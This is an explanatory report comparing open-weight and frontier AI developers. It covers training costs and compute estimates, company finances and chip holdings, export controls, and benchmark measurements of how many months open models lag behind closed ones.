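EleutherAI made its Pythia models for experiments. They range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained them all on data in the same order and released 154 checkpoints of each. In one experiment, the team reran the last part of training from a checkpoint, with masculine pronouns in the data changed to feminine ones. The resulting models showed less gender bias on a standard test. Because nothing else had changed, the researchers could attribute the difference to the pronouns.

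Other questions require searching the training text. Yuan He, then at the University of Oxford, and colleagues studied why a model may accept a fact stated one way but reject it in reverse. They counted how often the people and things involved appeared in Olmo's training data, and found that the difference in frequency helped explain the mistakes. He told Ai2 that the work was possible only with Olmo, because it was fully open. Researchers have also used Ai2's releases to find gaps in models' medical knowledge and to study how models reuse text that people wrote.

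Some of this research is fairly cheap. *LinMix* (2026) studied how to choose the proportions of different kinds of text in training data. It trained about 7,000 tiny models, most based on Olmo 2's design, and then checked the results on models with up to 4 billion parameters. The project took about 51,000 GPU-hours, or around $100,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. That is a lot for a university department, but less than 4% of the cost of Olmo 3's final training.

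Public projects also give more attention to languages with few speakers or little commercial value. About 40% of Apertus's training data is in languages other than English. The data covers more than 1,800 languages, though many must have very little text, and includes Romansh, one of Switzerland's four national languages. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, used Apertus for one version of its SEA-LION models for South-East Asian languages because researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data a model learned from.

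### Why they fall behind

Lack of computing power is only part of the reason. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2.1 million GPU-hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, about a third of what the larger Apertus used, yet gpt-oss is much better at mathematics and programming. One reason is that gpt-oss is a mixture-of-experts model with only about 5 billion active parameters. OpenAI could also draw on years of unpublished experiments and on its own stronger models, and the 2.1 million GPU-hours don't include the computing that went into those.

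Much of the gap comes from the later stages of training, in which a model learns to reason and use tools. Nathan Lambert, who worked on those stages for Olmo and left Ai2 in 2026, wrote in *Farewell Ai2* that fully open methods for this work were about as far behind as they had ever been and that the gap was growing. Companies have improved these methods quickly and publish only some of the details.

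Public projects also have less data. Apertus's developers use only public data that they can document and that comply with copyright rules, while companies can buy licensed material or use sources they don't disclose. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that this affects a model's general abilities. The Common Pile results suggest that the loss in ability is modest for small models.

Staff are harder to replace than data. A researcher who learns to train models at Ai2 becomes valuable to companies that can offer more money and far more chips. Lambert doesn't blame colleagues who leave, and he nearly joined a company himself. Short grants make it even harder to keep researchers, who have to decide whether to stay before they know if there will be another grant.

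### Should governments pay for something much bigger?

The ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project, which Lambert launched in August 2025, argues that the United States needs at least one laboratory with 10,000 or more leading chips dedicated to open models. At $2 per GPU-hour, running 10,000 chips all year would cost about $175 million, and the newest chips cost more. Such a laboratory could supply Apertus's entire allocation of GPU-hours in less than six weeks. Lambert then worked at Ai2, which would be an obvious candidate for the money, but the costs are easy to check.

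The economic argument for public funding is that open research is a public good. Any number of people can use a dataset or a set of checkpoints without using it up, but companies have less reason to pay for them because others can use them for free. If four-fifths of a training effort goes on experiments, publishing them could save other groups from repeating them. Public funding would also reduce dependence on companies such as Meta, which has changed its position on openness twice. The cost is modest by the industry's standards, since a year of the ATOM laboratory's computing would cost about 1% of what DeepSeek raised in its second funding round.

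Opponents can point to Ai2, whose board questioned whether charitable money was well spent on trying to keep up with technology giants. The same doubt applies to taxpayers' money. A public laboratory with 10,000 chips would still have far fewer than the frontier developers, and it could lose its best staff. The chips could also be used for other work. In Switzerland, Apertus takes a significant share of the public computing available for research, and its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledges some debate about this.

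The case for public money has also changed since 2025. The ATOM Project began partly because American companies were releasing few strong open models. Meta, Amazon and Reflection AI have released large open models since August 2026, so governments have less reason to fund a model just to have a capable American one to download. But they have as much reason as before to fund training data, checkpoints and experiments, which these companies still mostly keep private.

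Steady funding for medium-sized, fully open models therefore looks like a better use of public money than trying to match the frontier. It would support work like the Pythia and Olmo studies, and a ten-year commitment might persuade more researchers to stay. The best argument for building larger models is that some abilities and problems may appear only in them. Kimi K3 has nearly ninety times as many parameters as the largest Olmo 3 model, and researchers can't assume that findings from one apply to the other.

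## How do costs and computing power compare?

Renting chips for the final training run of a large open-weight model can cost as little as a few million dollars, which a start-up or a well-funded university programme can afford. Anthropic had operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the difference is spending outside the final run, on experiments, salaries and the chips used to answer customers' questions.

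### Estimating the size of a training run

Many developers publish a model's size and the amount of text they trained it on, but not what the training cost. Those two numbers are enough for a standard estimate of the arithmetic involved:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

An operation is one multiplication or addition. To process a token, a model multiplies each active parameter by another number and adds the result to a total, which takes two operations per parameter. Training also involves calculating how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more, for a total of about six per token. This estimate ignores the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, so it is slightly low for models trained on long documents.

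The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, or just under two months on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, and later stages took another 124,000. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

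DeepSeek released a larger model, V4-Pro, in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, which works out at 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about three times as many as for V3. At the chip speed and rental price used for V3, pretraining would have cost about $16 million. This is only a rough estimate because newer chips are faster and rental prices change.

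The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), from an American start-up and two partners, gives the figures for a cheaper model. The table also includes the larger version of Apertus, the Swiss universities' model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large (2026) | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
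| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

Training Apertus took nearly twice as many operations as training DeepSeek-V3, yet V3 is a much better model. The amount of computation in the final training run is therefore a poor measure of what a developer can do.

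### What the $5.6 million left out

The V3 figure became famous in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Many people took $5.6 million to be the price of catching up with OpenAI. On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared that AI companies would need far fewer chips.

DeepSeek's number is plausible, though some critics doubted it. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to estimate that a model like V3 should need about 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. The paper's cost estimate was only $2.9 million, mostly because it assumed cheaper chips. The chip-hour estimate shows that V3 didn't require an implausible breakthrough, though it can't prove that DeepSeek used the hours it reported.

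The bigger mistake was to treat the figure as DeepSeek's total spending. The V3 report says the figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one feature to see how much it matters. The figure also excludes salaries, data and failed attempts at earlier models. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips and had spent well over $500 million on them. That estimate and the V3 figure can both be right, because the V3 run needed only 2,048 chips for two months.

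Renting chips also looks much cheaper than buying them. At a hypothetical $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, not including servers, networking or a building. The developer could keep using the chips for years, but would have to pay for them upfront.

The formula for pretraining also leaves out post-training. DeepSeek listed post-training at just $10,000 for V3, partly because V3 learned to reason from the outputs of a model in the R1 series, whose own training isn't included in the total. The omission is larger for V4, because DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all.

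Z.ai's accounts show how large the missing costs can be. Z.ai released GLM-4.5, which has 32 billion active parameters, in July 2025 after training it on 23 trillion tokens. At V3's speed and price, that run would have cost about $7 million. The research group Epoch AI found in Z.ai's listing documents that the company spent $183 million on computing for research and development in the first half of 2025, about 26 times as much. Staff cost $72 million, and total spending was $312 million. Some of the research computing went to other models, so GLM-4.5 alone didn't cost $183 million. But to make one good model, a company usually also has to pay for others that get no public attention.

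### What the frontier developers spend

Anthropic had to publish its finances before selling shares to the public. Its updated securities filing of 2 November 2026 shows third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic therefore earned about $184 million a day, more than Z.ai earned in the first half of 2026.

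Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million, after a $974 million profit in the second quarter. It mainly blamed computing power bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. The operating loss is the better guide to the business. It was about three cents per dollar of revenue, compared with two or three dollars at Z.ai and MiniMax.

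Anthropic is betting on future demand. It has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it can pay what is due in the next year, but it can't pay the rest unless its revenue keeps growing or investors keep lending.

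The figures for OpenAI are older and come partly from press reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites cloud computing bills of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. Its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in late 2025, so it too was counting on rapid growth.

Google is harder to compare because its parent company, Alphabet, doesn't report the finances of its AI models separately. Alphabet took in more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising, so Google can pay for its models out of other profits, as Meta does. Alphabet is spending roughly $200 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, but those data centres also run Google Search and YouTube. Google rents some of the capacity to other companies, including Anthropic, so it also makes money when a rival grows.

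### How many chips each developer has

Companies use different chips, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022. One of Google's newest chips equals about 2.3 H100s. The measure doesn't account for memory or the connections between chips, which also affect training.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

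| Developer | H100-equivalents (central estimate) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The OpenAI estimate is probably the most reliable of the first four. OpenAI disclosed that its computers used about 1.9 gigawatts of power, and Epoch AI worked out how many chips that would run. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bills gave almost the same answer. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. This is weak evidence because it comes from a rival, and Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of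 OpenAI's. The bill could be lower because Anthropic uses cheaper chips from Amazon and Google and may have added much of its capacity late in the year.

Even the low end of these ranges is far larger than the V3 run. If OpenAI could have used all its chips at once, it would have finished the V3 run in under two hours. In practice, nobody can spread one training run across that many chips, and many of them were in use for ChatGPT.

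The table also shows that not all open developers are short of chips. Meta had about a million H100-equivalents before it released Muse Spark Open, and Amazon and Nvidia make their own chips. The shortage mainly affects start-ups, non-profits and Chinese companies.

### Export controls

Even well-funded Chinese developers have limited access to advanced AI chips, because the United States has restricted sales to China since October 2022. Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers. It calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

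That is a particular problem for mixture-of-experts models, whose experts sit on different chips, so the program constantly has to send tokens from one chip to another. DeepSeek wrote software that moves data for some tokens while the chips calculate with others, so the chips didn't sit idle. It also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less time and memory. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that technical commentators partly credited R1's low cost to engineering under these controls.

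The US government banned the H800 as well in October 2023, more than a year before V3 came out. But in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the faster H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Some developers face extra limits. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Z.ai is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, so American suppliers need a licence to sell to it.

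Chinese chips can replace some of the missing supply. Z.ai already runs its models on them, and *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training every parameter of DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips. This is encouraging for Chinese developers, although pretraining a model of that size from scratch is a much bigger job.

Anthropic argues that export controls protect a large American lead in computing power, which it calls the most important ingredient for frontier models. Anthropic has an interest in the controls because they restrict its competitors, but it is probably right that they hold Chinese developers back. DeepSeek has published its efficient methods, and American companies can use them on far more chips. This weakens the argument, which some people make, that the controls failed because the chip shortage forced DeepSeek to become more efficient.

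### Why one training run doesn't explain the gap

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That was less than most outsiders had assumed. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the total includes post-training. A commenter there thinks Anthropic's largest models, such as Fable, probably used more.

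Most of these Claude models therefore used no more than about ten times as many operations as V4-Pro's pretraining, and the true gap is smaller if DeepSeek's post-training was substantial. At V3's speed and price, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $160 million, which is less than Anthropic takes in on an average day. If DeepSeek could get the chips, it could pay for dozens of such runs with the money from its second funding round.

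Anthropic spends much more on the work surrounding a model's final training run than on the run itself. Epoch AI estimates from press reports of the company's projections that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025, enough to pay for 25 training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. OpenAI also used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work besides the final training of released models.

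More chips let researchers test more ideas at once and on larger models, where methods that worked on small models may fail. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that many recent improvements came from better algorithms rather than simply more computing, but that computing remains an important basis for research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Both can be true because researchers need chips to find out which algorithms work. The long-term advantage of having more chips depends on how quickly other developers can copy the results.

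Serving users can take even more computing than training. Reading or producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a third of what training takes. A model has therefore used about as much arithmetic in service as in training once it has handled three times as many tokens as it was trained on. V4-Pro reaches that point at 99 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's two most popular models recently handled nearly four times that number in thirty days on OpenRouter alone. Providers can avoid some of the work by storing results for text that users send repeatedly, but a popular model soon costs more to run than it did to train.

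Anthropic's and Z.ai's spending differed most on computing to serve customers. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's cost at $2.7 billion in 2025, while Z.ai spent $9 million in the first half of that year. At those rates, Anthropic spent about 150 times as much as Z.ai on serving customers, compared with about 11 times as much on research computing.

This gap is less serious than it looks because an open developer can leave much of the serving to others, giving up the income. Fireworks AI and other inference providers have their own chips, and OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Developers can also reduce the computing and memory their models need. With a million tokens of input, V4-Pro needs only 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and a tenth of the memory to keep track of earlier text.

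Frontier developers also run short of computing power. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's servers couldn't keep up with demand, so paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. Anthropic then bought expensive short-term capacity, which helped push it into a loss. A company that has published its weights can send customers to other providers when its own servers are full.

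### Six developers compared

The table leaves out Google and Meta because their AI finances are mixed up with much larger businesses. Figures labeled "estimated" include press reports. The chip counts for Z.ai and MiniMax come from dividing their research computing costs by $2 per chip-hour, so they exclude the chips that serve customers. The money figures measure different things, and DeepSeek's is a single sum that may have to last for years.

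| Developer | Money | Computing power | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion revenue, July–September 2026 (disclosed) | 1.2 million H100-equivalents, December 2025 (estimated) | About 2,500, early 2026 (estimated) |
| OpenAI | $16.3 billion spent on cloud computing, 2025 (estimated) | 1.7 million H100-equivalents, December 2025 (estimated) | About 4,500, early 2026 (estimated) |
| DeepSeek | $15.8 billion raised in its second round, November 2026 (estimated) | Access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of several types, January 2025 (estimated) | About 160, 2025 (estimated) |
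| Z.ai | $142 million revenue, January–June 2026 (disclosed) | About 21,000 H100-equivalents for research, January–June 2025 (estimated) | 883, June 2025 (disclosed) |
| MiniMax | $117 million revenue, January–June 2026 (disclosed) | About 11,000 H100-equivalents for research, January–September 2025 (estimated) | 385, September 2025 (disclosed) |
| Ai2 | About $30 million a year from its largest grant, shared with four universities, August 2025 (disclosed) | 1,024 H100 chips for Olmo 3, 2025 (disclosed) | About 200, March 2026 (estimated) |

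## How far behind are open models?

At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best models from frontier developers, even though those developers have far more chips and money than Moonshot AI or Z.ai. Other methods put the gap at anywhere from two to eight months, sometimes for the same model. Open models also do much worse on some kinds of work than an average suggests.

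### Counting the days

Researchers count an open-weight model's lag from the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed ones, using major releases since May 2024. Raschka compared their scores on the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, and counted only closed models that the public could use. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were published on 4 November 2026, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so Kimi was 64 days behind.

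By 3 December it was 93 days behind. No better open model had come out in the 29 days since its release, so the best open score was still one that closed models had reached on 1 September. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, and then it drops. Lags measured on release day therefore make open models look closer to closed ones than they usually are.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind on release |
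|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

These figures don't show a steady trend. Llama 3.1 was closer to the frontier in 2024 than Kimi K3 was two years later.

Ergo scored 323 on the Progress Index, a score that Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier, on 9 June. That lag is long compared with K3.1 Pro's but short for an American open model. On the Interconnects podcast in early December, Nathan Lambert said that American open models had usually been eight or nine months behind and Chinese ones four to six.

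The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot launched K3 on its own service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Raschka uses the date the weights came out, and using the launch date instead would shorten K3's lag by about eleven days.

The 93-day lag measures how long ago closed models passed a score of 337, not how soon open models will match the best closed one. On 3 December that was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368. An open developer could take more or less than 93 days to reach that score.

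### What goes into an index score

The Progress Index combines many tests using item response theory, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*. Exam designers developed this method to compare students who answer questions of different difficulty. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar method and explains it in its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, CAISI (2026). Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

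p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI's software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It can therefore include old tests that are too easy for new models, which helps compare models released years apart.

CAISI then converts abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4-Pro had an even chance of solving.

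The formula gives each model one ability score across all kinds of tasks, so a model that is excellent at programming and weak at science can get the same score as one that is fairly good at both. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, similarly objects to describing the gap as a single distance, because this hides which abilities open models have and which they lack.

### Four months, or seven, or eight

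Using its own index of general ability, Epoch AI found in October 2025 that open models were three months behind on average. In May 2026, it put the average gap since January at four months, or eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An average over several models is more reliable than any one comparison because scores for individual models are much less certain. Moonshot's K2.6, for example, scored 151.6, with a confidence interval of 148 to 159 that includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

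METR, a non-profit, times human experts on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, that length was about 12 hours. Mozilla fitted trend lines to METR's data and found that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. Closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means that, at any given time, the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction of METR's method.

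Other researchers looked at particular skills. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models were about seven months behind at answering questions about photos of partly built IKEA furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a version of Epoch AI's index made up of cybersecurity tests. The best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place the model between GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and GPT-5.5, released in April, and warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

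In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute reports its own security tests. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. The institute also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier, though the institute treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind.

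| Who measured it, and when | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, five subject areas | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models, general ability | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture photos | About 7 months |
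| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 3 months |

Some of these differences come from how the lag was measured. Barry's figure is the lag in mid-October, at least a month after the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, while UK AISI counted from each model's release. UK AISI found a lag of six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025, so by its measure open models have been catching up in cybersecurity. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from each one.

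It isn't clear whether cybersecurity is a particular weakness of open models. Epoch AI's figures suggest that it is, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap in cybersecurity than overall. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier in cybersecurity and one from six months earlier overall.

### Cycles and trend lines

Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis think a single trend line for all these years is a mistake, because people stop using a test once most models do well on it. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In their account, each era starts when a frontier developer makes an important advance. The developer's new model jumps ahead, other companies work out how the developer did it, and the gap closes until the next advance.

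DeepSeek-R1 fits this account well. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek published R1's weights 130 days later, the same lag Raschka gives.

Cloutier and colleagues tested the leading models of each era with tests from that era. The first era's tests included school mathematics problems, trivia and short coding tasks. They found that in each era, open models took half as long to match the first closed model as they had in the previous era.

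Three eras allow only two comparisons, and the researchers chose the tests partly by personal taste. Each era's first closed model is also an easier target than the best closed model available when the open model comes out. Open developers could match the first model faster each time while the leading closed models moved further ahead. The result is therefore compatible with Epoch AI's finding that the average lag rose slightly, from three months to four.

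The cycle also explains why people so often announce that open models have nearly caught up. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) notes that a new open model sets off this discussion every four to six months. Since the lag is always smallest just after a release, each announcement can look reasonable even if the lag hasn't changed over the long term.

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) showed how badly a trend line can mislead. Jamie Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, plotted open models' lag on the Intelligence Index, another measure from Artificial Analysis. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026.

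Dborin did not take this date seriously and repeated the calculation for 18 of Artificial Analysis's measures. The average lag across them stayed almost flat, at just under five months. The lag in programming had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other measures had grown moderately. The headline trend therefore depended heavily on the improvement in programming, which can't be repeated because so little of that lag remains.

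On 3 December, the best open model was 93 days behind on Raschka's measure. The flat average was closer to this result than the trend line was, although this is an inexact test of the prediction because the Progress Index and the Intelligence Index are different.

According to Mozilla, the length of task that open models can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. These rates come from a period in which open developers were catching up on an advance that others had already made, so extrapolating from them would be the same error. If both rates continued, open models would draw level in about eleven months, but Mozilla doesn't predict this.

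### Do public tests flatter open models?

Developers can see the questions in a public test before they train their next model. They may train on the answers by accident, because the questions are on the web, or buy training data that closely resembles the test. The model's score then rises more than its ability. Closed developers can do this too, so public tests favour open models only if open developers do it more.

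Amazon compared Ergo with other models on public tests and on tasks from its own businesses, which it had kept out of Ergo's training. Amazon ran most of the tests itself and took the other results from independent leaderboards. Higher scores are better, and the last three columns are closed models:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | GLM-5.3 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
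| DeepSWE (public, programming) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 69.5 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public, programming) | 63.3 | 46.2 | 36.9 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 13.1 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (public, programming) | 29.3 | 31.5 | 30.2 | 62.3 | 69.9 | 9.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (public) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 5.7 | 61.2 | 70.2 | 6.3 |
| Amazon's software tasks (held out) | 58.6 | 65.4 | 44.3 | 85.3 | 78.7 | 55.3 |
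| Amazon's very long tasks (held out) | 13.1 | 20.5 | 9.7 | 60.1 | 72.6 | 7.3 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, beats the closed Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on DeepSWE but trails it by 26.7 points on Amazon's software tasks, so looking only at DeepSWE would make it seem that open models had caught up.

But secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 5.5 scores far above every open model on two public tests, FrontierSWE v2 and the science test. A public test can separate the best models while it is still difficult, but DeepSWE seems to be too easy. Eight of the models that Amazon compared on it scored between 67 and 78.

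Amazon's results also call for some caution, because the company wanted Ergo to look better than other open models and chose tasks of the kind it had built Ergo to do. That might explain why Ergo beats Kimi on Amazon's own tasks but usually loses to it on public ones. Amazon had less reason to exaggerate how far Ergo trails Opus 5.5, although it also sells access to closed models.

CAISI has no model to sell, and it committed to its tests before seeing the results. One of the tests, PortBench, isn't public. It requires a model to rewrite a small program in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works. GLM-5.2 scored close to GPT-5.5 on the well-known public programming test SWE-Bench Verified (75 against 81), but far behind it on PortBench (42 against 78).

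The measured lag can depend heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests in DeepSeek's own report, V4-Pro was about as good as closed models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.6 in mathematics but scored lower on PortBench (44 to 60) and on ARC-AGI-2 (46 to 63), a set of abstract puzzles that are mostly kept from developers.

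CAISI is part of the US government, which wants America to stay ahead of China, so readers may reasonably question its neutrality. Its methods seem fair. It ran V4-Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check for mistakes. But it gave all models the same token budget, which could hurt a cheap model that does better when it can work for longer.

The evidence that open developers deliberately train for tests is weaker. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) suspected that Kimi K3 was trained this way because it seemed brittle outside the usual tests, but Clark offered this as an impression and co-founded Anthropic, a competitor. In a review of GLM-5.3, Lambert wrote that Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public tests than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because good results help its share price. But he also described buying data for weak areas as common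 across the industry and thought GLM-5.3's scores were genuine. A simpler explanation is that GLM-5.3 is narrower, since Z.ai concentrated on programming and left out images, while larger companies have to satisfy many more kinds of customers.

Public tests, especially older programming tests, make open models look better than they are. But much of this effect probably comes from what the tests cover rather than from cheating.

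### Where the gap is widest

A short lag can matter a great deal, as results on Amazon's very long tasks show. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 13.1, above the 7.3 of GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026, but Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. In less than eight months, closed models had gone from failing nearly all of these tasks to completing most of them. Kimi still usually fails, which matters more to a customer with such tasks than its being a few months behind.

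Open models are also worse at using very long documents. Mozilla cites a test in which a model has to find several facts hidden in a million tokens of text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of them, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released two months later, found 41%. V4-Pro can accept that much text cheaply, but evidently it doesn't use all of it well.

In science, open models are closer to closed ones at answering questions than at carrying out tasks. V4-Pro got 90% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, compared with 96% for GPT-5.5. On Terminal-Bench Science, where models have to carry out scientific tasks on a computer, no open model in Amazon's comparison reached 36, while GPT-6 Astra, the best OpenAI model included, scored 67.9.

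The gap is smaller for office work. On Artificial Analysis's (2026) test of professional tasks, Kimi K3 scored 1,668 in July, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 (1,600) but behind Claude Fable 5 (1,760). These are Elo ratings, as used in chess, and with a 92-point lead Fable 5 would be expected to beat Kimi K3 in about 63% of direct comparisons. K3.1 Pro later scored 1,672 on a different office test, ahead of GPT-6 Astra (1,570) but behind Opus 5.5, which led with 1,797.

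Such scores don't show how long a model takes. On Artificial Analysis's office test in July, K3 averaged 83 steps and 120,000 output tokens per task. It took about two and a half times as long as Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Part of the delay came from Moonshot's slow servers, and another inference provider might run the same weights faster.

Open models are sometimes ahead. K3 went straight to first place in a test of website design, in which developers choose the better of two results without knowing which model made them. But K3 was still behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's overall index, so Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) generalized too far from one skill when it treated the design result as evidence that China had drawn level.

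Tests based on real work are less encouraging. Epoch AI gave six models, some of them open, eleven tasks from its own work, including making graphics and writing short research articles. Mantell and Stewart report that no model could reliably meet Epoch AI's standards. The closed models did best on well-defined work such as programming and data analysis, but the open models struggled even with that. Eleven tasks from one organisation are a small sample, though developers probably could not have trained their models for them.

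### Closed models that nobody can use yet

Nearly all of these comparisons measure the lag from the day a closed model became available. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, the technical gap is larger than the published lag.

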